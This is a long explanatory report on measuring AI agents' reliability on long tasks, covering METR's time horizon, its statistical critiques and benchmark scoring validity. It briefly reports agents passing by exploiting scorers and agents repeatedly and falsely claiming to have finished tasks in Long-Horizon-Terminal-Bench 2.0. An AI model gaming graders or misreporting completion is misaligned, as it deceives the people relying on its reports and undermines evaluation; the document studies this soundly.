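A constant hazard did not fit the human results. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply less than 1% at twelve hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% at twelve hours, but that is the figure for six.) Their actual success rate at twelve hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve may mix people of different ability.

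In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which adds a shape parameter $k$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. A value of $k = 1$ means a constant hazard, and a lower value means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better than a constant hazard predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, compared with one seventieth under a constant hazard. Ord warns that horizons at such extreme success rates are very uncertain, since the Weibull and METR's curve fit about equally well but give 99% horizons that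 differ by a factor of twenty.

### Steps and tasks differ in difficulty

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents do not become safer as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. Its average success rate falls to 50% at about 45 minutes. A single half-life of that length would predict about 2.5% success at four hours, but the actual average is 25%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord's original essay mentions this possibility in a footnote.

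Zhao proved more generally that a success curve of the form METR uses, unless it is too steep, is consistent with a constant, falling or rising hazard within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can narrow this down. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls, and for several frontier models it appeared to rise. But this reading assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same length, and Zhao's own experiments show that this can be false. We therefore can't tell from the final results of METR's runs whether agents become more or less reliable during a task.

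Steps within a task also differ in difficulty. A 37% success rate over 100 steps could come from 99% accuracy on every step, or from 99 trivial steps and one that the model gets right 37% of the time. If the task doubled in length, the success rate would fall to 13% in the first case, but in the second it would fall only if the added steps included another hard one.

Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on METR's data, allows for this by replacing $p^n$ with a product of unequal probabilities:

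$$P(\text{success}) = \pi_1 \pi_2 \cdots \pi_n$$

Each $\pi_i$ is the chance of doing step $i$ well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough. Ududec's fit explained why some AI models tend to beat or miss METR's predictions on the same tasks. It did not explain a similar pattern among tasks, so Ududec's model is still missing something about the particular tasks.

### Some failures recur on every attempt

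An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks might have an even chance on each task, as the half-life account implies, or it might solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never. Running the agent repeatedly on the same tasks shows which is closer to the truth.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by the same model on the same task in METR's data for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. If the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human, and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. The more likely explanation is that tasks that take humans the same time differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given model, which could produce this result even if the runs didn't influence each other.

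Unanimity must be compared with a prediction because it depends on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time. Three independent runs of this system all agree 73% of the time, but eight all agree only 43% of the time.

*scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses in single-cell biology, shows both patterns. Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, attempted each of 21 tasks three times and passed 16 of the 63 runs. It failed all three runs on 13 tasks and passed all three on two, so its runs had the same result on 15 of the 21 tasks. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, we would expect about nine such tasks. GPT-5.4, in a harness called PI, passed only six runs, each on a different task, which is about what we would expect under that assumption.

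Letting an agent retry a task can help less than its average success rate suggests. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Opus 4.8 would have passed at least one of three attempts on about 58% of the tasks. It did so on 38%. More attempts help when failures are due to chance, but do little for tasks the model can't do.

### Agents sometimes repair their mistakes

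The basic model also assumes that a mistake is final, whereas a real agent may see an error message and fix the problem. Wang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to illustrate how much recovery could matter. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without failing. If it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an existing error, about 60% do. The rate of new errors is the same in both cases, so a test of isolated steps would not reveal the difference.

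Less is known about how often agents recover from errors in practice. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a check flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

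These figures are weak evidence of how often agents recover overall, because they come from failed runs, and a run in which the agent repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded. Wang and colleagues also cite a result that includes successes, from an early coding agent built on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After a failed edit, that rate fell to 57.2%, so the agent still recovered more often than not. Difficult code may account for some of the drop, since it makes both the first failure and later ones more likely.

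Serval tested error recovery by adding 10 to the model's record count partway through a run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, correctly adding one at each step but never fixing the total. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. An agent that can check its work against an outside source may therefore do much better than its unaided accuracy suggests.

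### Keeping a long task on course

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because the steps don't serve the goal. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues use "coherence" to mean keeping actions consistent with one evolving understanding of the goal and the plan. An agent loses coherence when it forgets an earlier decision, drifts towards a different goal or declares a half-finished job done. The dictionary task can't reveal such failures, because Sinha and colleagues supply the plan one word at a time. They therefore call improvement on the task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

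Returning the agent to its state just before the original error would have been enough to save only 35 of the 95 failed runs. Wang and colleagues traced the fault in 56 runs to a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, so more accurate execution would not have saved those runs either.

Choosing a good plan also requires foresight. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decision points in long tasks and found that accuracy falls as the consequences of a choice lie further ahead. Models reasoned longest about the choices with the most distant consequences, but this didn't help much. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy by 0.2 points and raised that of the related model GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2 points. *The Tasteful Agent* suggests that the evidence needed to decide often appears only later in the task. A test made of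 separate short steps doesn't measure this kind of judgement, however many steps it contains.

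## Human completion time as a scale of difficulty

Item response theory estimates each task's difficulty from the AI models' own results. This ranks the models, but the units mean nothing outside the test, so a reader can learn little about what a model can do from an ability score of 1.4. METR uses almost the same statistics but measures difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the resulting measure, the 50% time horizon. METR's chart of time horizons against model release dates has since become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

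### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks that take a person from about a second to more than twenty hours. In the January 2026 suite, 157 of the 228 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 were very short software tasks, and the last five came from RE-Bench, a set of harder machine learning problems. An automatic scorer passes or fails each attempt.

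METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's human time is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically has about four human attempts. METR has no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

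The AI model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers check for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer and correct their scores. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the number of minutes a human takes to complete the task. The model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task are $\alpha$, and they fall by $\beta$ each time $t$ doubles. METR picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 variants of one problem counts as four tasks.

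At a 50% chance of success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

$$T_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose the fit gives $\alpha = 4.2$ and $\beta = 0.7$. The horizon is then $2^6$, or 64 minutes, and each doubling of the human time roughly halves the odds of success.

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 4 minutes | 2.8 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
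| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1.4 | 20% |
| 17 hours | −2.8 | 6% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. These invented numbers are close to METR's real estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its data and refits the curve to each sample. The interval shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks of the same kind. It does not account for errors in the human times, which the fit treats as exact.

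### What the horizon does not mean

A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

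The people METR times are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might do the same job much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents noticeably less work than an experienced employee does in a working day. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most work, which widens the gap further.

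METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, warns against delegating every task shorter than a model's horizon, because some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because the AI's remaining failures may be more complex and take a person longer to sort out.

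METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% at every length, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear, because none of METR's tasks involves a conversation with another person, whereas most months-long projects do. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who works for three years with regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works for three years alone. Kwa says the method cannot distinguish between the two.

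### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails. By the start of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released that January, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, but the extra tasks still narrowed the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon. The old suite gave a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The new one gave 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

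The range widened again with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes over 30 hours, so the upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

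Models in this range are hard to separate. Suppose one has a horizon of 8 hours and another 16 hours, both with the slope from the example above. On tasks of about 11 hours, they would succeed 41% and 59% of the time. By the formula for unpaired scores, confirming that gap with one attempt per task would take roughly 127 tasks per model, all of about that length. Using the same tasks for both models and repeating attempts reduces the number METR needs, but the close resemblance between many of its tasks increases it.

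When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

With so few tasks, a handful can change a result substantially. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, recalculated the horizons without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, which has five tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed successfully.

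A result like that raises the suspicion that the developer trained on the test. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons in the 1–4 hour range, which contained only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A lab could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the high scores are genuine, because RE-Bench rewards optimising a program's performance and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at that. If Barry is right, the model's horizon still depends heavily on how many optimisation tasks METR happened to include.

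### The November 2026 update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November, evaluating public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks.

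*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original 2025 analysis.

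Progress in 2026 was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. The comparison is loose because Cotra was forecasting results on the older suite.

The new tasks also make human time harder to measure. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and METR already had to estimate the times for most tasks of eight hours or more. Estimates probably matter even more for the longest new tasks.

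### Equal multiples are not equal gains

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two are comparable. They kept METR's equation but replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f$, which can bend but never fall:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

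All 26 AI models share the same $f$, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's version were exactly right, $f$ would be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI.

Where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. If a model near a 50% success rate gains 0.3 in log-odds, or about 7 percentage points, and log-odds fall by 0.7 per doubling of human time, its horizon grows by a factor of 1.35. If log-odds fall by only 0.1 per doubling, the same gain increases the horizon by a factor of eight, from 3 minutes to 24, for example. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

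Nguyen and Fithian also checked how well each version predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Both of their statistical models did better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the curves nearly coincide. The finding therefore affects how we should read the early part of METR's chart more than it affects recent horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

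METR's chart may be a better guide to models' ability than to human time. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability $\alpha$ without converting it to minutes, and stretched the scale to fit METR's published horizons. The result matched those horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR seems to have produced a reasonable ability scale with slightly wrong labels in minutes by forcing a straight line through the flat region.

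Nobody knows what shape the curve takes beyond the old suite's limit of 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the straight line. Another flat stretch between a day and a month would make models seem to progress quickly through that range, while a steep one would make progress seem to stall.

To say that one advance was larger than another, we need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. Straightening out $f$ does not answer this objection, because equal steps in log-odds may not be equal steps in capability.

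### How long the tasks really take

The scale depends on who METR times and how. The people it times are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Critics question how well this group represents the people whose work the horizon is supposed to describe. METR partly agrees. It believes its times are probably too long for someone who knows the project, and Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would also be faster. Kwa replies that METR had to choose some convention and that applying it consistently matters most.

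METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter than they are. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, but METR averages only the successful attempts, so the slowest people tend to drop out of the average. METR ignored the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

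The recorded task lengths are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, so many of the tasks that METR records as longest probably take less time than recorded, and a model that solves them gets too much credit.

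Barry estimated this effect in two ways. Counting every task of more than eight hours as exactly eight reduced the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Barry also added extra noise to the human times and used the resulting change in horizons to extrapolate back to the case with no noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

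These corrections partly offset each other, and nobody has yet combined them all. For now, an individual horizon is best read as an order of magnitude. When the published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. On this view, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

### The choice of curve

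METR's curve has only two parameters for each model, so results on very short tasks influence the estimate for very long ones. If a strong model fails a few trivial tasks, the curve has to slope more gently to fit those failures, and it can then reach 50% at a longer task length.

Barry demonstrated this with Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the record strictly better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

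Barry then tried about ten other ways to fit the data, including simple averages over tasks of similar length and curves that allow for occasional careless failures. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted held-out tasks gave all AI models the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian adopted it as their baseline.

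METR also found a mistake in its software, which until March 2026 penalised steep curves and made all the slopes slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR replies to objections about the curve that it wanted a method people could easily understand and had too few tasks to estimate more parameters. Most of the alternatives also give estimates within the published intervals. Barry considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and the 40% drop from leaving out the public tasks supports this.

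Critics disagree about whether the 80% horizons are too long or too short. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long because METR's figures apply to a task of middling difficulty for its length. Among tasks that take people equally long, some are far harder for AI than others, and Moss reasons that the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Barry's alternative curves mostly point towards longer 80% horizons. A tenfold overstatement is difficult to accept, since METR fits its curve to the results of all its tasks and the hard ones should already have pulled it down. But the disagreement is a good reason to put less weight on the 80% figures than on the 50% ones.

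### Why the trend holds up better than the horizons

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider. If METR's human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

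If every recorded human completion time is twice the true one, every horizon is also twice its true length, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors in the recorded times distort the trend only if they change with task length. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the 1-hour tasks really take an hour but the 16-hour tasks really take eight, there were only three doublings, or one every 5.3 months.

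An error of that kind is quite possible, because METR measured human completion times for most of the short tasks but estimated them for most of the long ones. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa expects little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths in the suite vary by a factor of about 10,000. ErnestScribbler describes another possible error, which can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

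Changing the tasks had more effect on the trend than any of ErnestScribbler's corrections. When METR moved to the larger suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and admits it had no rigid rule for selecting them. METR also changed the harness at the same time, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

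METR can also defend its method by pointing to several sets of tasks from other fields, where it found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed widely. Compared with the original tasks, horizons were fairly similar for maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Kwa says Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

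Nathan Witkin does not accept this defence. His essay *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, criticises the use of the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. In a reply to readers, also in Transformer, he argues that the other benchmarks share METR's faults: annotators often guessed the human times instead of measuring them, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and the leading labs train hard on all of them. The trends might then agree because of common errors.

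Guessed times are a less serious problem for the trend than training, because they would distort it only if the guesses got worse as tasks got longer. If labs put more effort each year into the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, horizons would grow faster than ability at other work, in every field at once. METR takes a similar view. Kwa writes that any task with an automatic scorer can also be used for training, so it is very hard to build a suite of such tasks that doesn't overstate performance in real work. The trend is good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined, checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence about other work.

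### Where human time predicts AI success poorly

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Across METR's software suite as a whole, human completion time strongly predicts difficulty for AI, although the relationship is weak for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Human time predicts little for some other kinds of task.

Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, human completion time had a low correlation with AI success, and METR itself questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure there. The time a person spends on such a question may depend largely on how much of the video they have to watch, which does not necessarily make the question hard for a model.

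Another example is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. Kwa reports not knowing why. Prices are only indirect evidence of those hours, since a client might pay more because a job is urgent or because few people offer the skill. Still, the result is awkward for METR because these are software tasks, where its method works best.

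The broadest exception comes from Mertens and colleagues (2026), who had workers evaluate AI performance on thousands of tasks from across the labour market. According to Nguyen and Fithian, human time predicted AI success poorly on these tasks too. These tasks are much closer than METR's suite to what most people do at work, so it is risky to generalise from a time horizon measured on software tasks to jobs in general.

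If human time barely predicts whether a model succeeds, the equation still produces a horizon, but the number is close to meaningless. For example, if the log-odds of success fall by only 0.05 each time the human time doubles, a gain of about 7 percentage points in success rate multiplies the horizon by 64. The horizon could go from 16 minutes to 17 hours even though the model had improved only slightly at tasks of any length.

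Human time can predict a model's success well even when the model's horizon is short. Models have short horizons on visual computer tasks, for example, but the horizon describes their performance well if success falls steadily as the tasks get longer. When success barely depends on human time, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that researchers can still estimate ability and difficulty from the AI results alone, as in ordinary item response theory. Researchers may also find a better outside measure of difficulty. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian doubt that it will be human time.

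## What counts as success: tests, partial credit and human review

METR's equation treats each attempt as a pass or a failure, so the time horizon depends on how attempts are scored. Scoring a multiple-choice test only requires comparing letters with an answer key. For a repaired program or a finished website, somebody has to decide what to check, and a poor check can distort the results as much as a poor choice of tasks.

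### Outcome validity and task validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Outcome validity means the scorer passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test targets.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, falls short on outcome validity. Each problem is an issue (a bug report or a request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of edits). The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen, to check that the patch resolves the issue and that the rest of the program still works. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents had passed with wrong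 patches on 5.2% of the problems because the tests missed important cases. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect.

Task validity fails in τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged booking. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, so it would score 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. The scoring of the bookings is correct, but an agent can pass these tasks without being able to apply the rules.

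Scores can also be too low. Thirteen of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of the original OSWorld broke when the websites they relied on changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

The two kinds of scoring error matter at different levels of ability. If an agent truly succeeds at a rate $s$, and the scorer wrongly passes a share $f$ of its failures and wrongly fails a share $r$ of its successes, the measured rate is

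$$s(1-r) + (1-s)f$$

Suppose grading passes 10% of failed attempts ($f$) and rejects 5% of successful ones ($r$). An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time then scores 78%, which is close enough for most purposes. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 27%. One that succeeds 2% of the time scores almost 12%, and about five in six of its passes are wrongful. Success rates on long tasks are often low, so wrongful passes are a bigger worry there than wrongful rejections.

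A scorer that checks only whether the agent reached its goal will also miss damage elsewhere. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and compares the whole database before and after each run. One task includes deleting a cancelled event from a calendar, and the comparison would show whether the agent deleted anything else.

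### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

Suppose a task has ten parts, and a model has the same independent probability of getting each one right. With partial credit, its score is the share of parts it gets right, while with all-or-nothing scoring it passes only if all ten are right.

| Chance of getting each part right | Average partial credit | All-or-nothing pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
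| 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 59.9% |

If successive models improved by one row at a time, partial credit would rise steadily, while the pass rate would stay near zero for three models and then rise sharply. Someone who saw only the pass rate might conclude that the later models had acquired a new ability.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about the "emergent" abilities that researchers had reported, which seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In the GPT-3 family, arithmetic ability seemed to jump with model size when the scorer demanded an exactly correct answer. It improved smoothly when the scorer instead counted how much of the answer was wrong. The choice of metric can therefore create an apparent jump in ability. The jump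 in usefulness may still be real, because a customer who needs all ten parts gets very little from the models in the first three rows.

Partial credit helps most when models rarely finish the whole task. By the formula for unpaired scores, distinguishing a model that gets each of a task's ten parts right 50% of the time from one that does so 60% of the time takes about 2,130 tasks with all-or-nothing scoring and 39 with partial credit. For models at 90% and 95%, the numbers are 59 and about 43. The advantage is also smaller if a mistake in one part ruins the next, because the ten results are then not independent.

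Partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores can rank agents differently. If one agent always completes nine of a task's ten parts, and another completes all ten in 80% of its attempts and none in the rest, the first gets more partial credit (90% against 80%) but never finishes the task.

### Grading the subtasks of long work

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, give partial credit on 46 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. An automatic grader divides each task into $K$ subtasks, gives each a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

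$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

The weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ add up to 1 and are equal by default, though the final goal sometimes gets more weight. A subtask may be scored as yes or no, such as whether a service responds, or on a sliding scale, such as how close a reproduced figure comes to the original or what share of a game's levels the agent wins. Most of the credit depends on hidden cases, so an agent gains little by tailoring its work to the visible examples. A task counts as solved if $R$ is at least 0.95, or exactly 1 under the strict rule.

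Ten of the 17 models solved no tasks under the strict rule, so pass rate could not distinguish them, but partial credit distinguished some. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 solved no tasks even at the 0.95 threshold, but Kimi averaged 0.25 and Grok 0.10, and five of Kimi's runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Smaller differences are less reliable, such as the range from 0.27 to 0.32 in the averages of models that solved one task. With 46 tasks, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

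Across all models, 6.4% of runs solved the task and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The other 62.8% made some measurable progress but would count as failures in a pass rate.

The successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), has 77 tasks and covers newer models. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, 37, and had an average score of 0.69. On 30 tasks in which agents had to reproduce the behaviour of a program they could not see, the pass/fail score averaged 0.221 and partial credit averaged 0.653. The grader assigns each attempt to one of six ordered stages, and a different spacing of the stages would have given a different average, so 0.653 does not mean that the agents did 65% of the work.

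The grader also checks the work every 30 minutes, which can show when an agent has made its earlier work worse. In 65 of more than a thousand runs, mostly in games and puzzles, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes.

Partial credit is misleading when a nearly finished job has no value. One task is to complete a computer chip design so that it passes checks on timing, manufacturing rules, circuit layout, area and power. If the five checks had equal weight, a design that failed only the manufacturing check would score 0.8, even though nobody could make the chip.

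On a legal task from the first version, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87. A client who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to check all of them. The agents' own reports would not help much, because in the second version 92% of their claims to have finished came in runs that never passed. The harness checked each claim and sent the agent back to work if it was false, so some agents claimed to have finished dozens of times in one run.

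Chen and colleagues raise another concern about partial credit. Developers increasingly train agents with rewards for intermediate steps, and those rewards may rest on the same assumptions about progress as the benchmarks do. An agent could then learn to earn credit for steps without getting better at finishing the job, and the benchmark scores would not reveal the lack of improvement.

For many jobs, a more useful measure of unfinished work is how long a person would need to finish it. METR estimated this when it compared automated scoring with human review.

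### Tests and human reviewers disagree

METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored the same agent's work by tests and by human review. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had resolved each issue in 20 minutes to four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, each for a different issue, and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood.

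Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time for the original work. By that measure the patches were quite useful, although none was finished.

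Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would include none of them about one time in sixteen. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, and they knew that an AI had written the patches.

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed most of this. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

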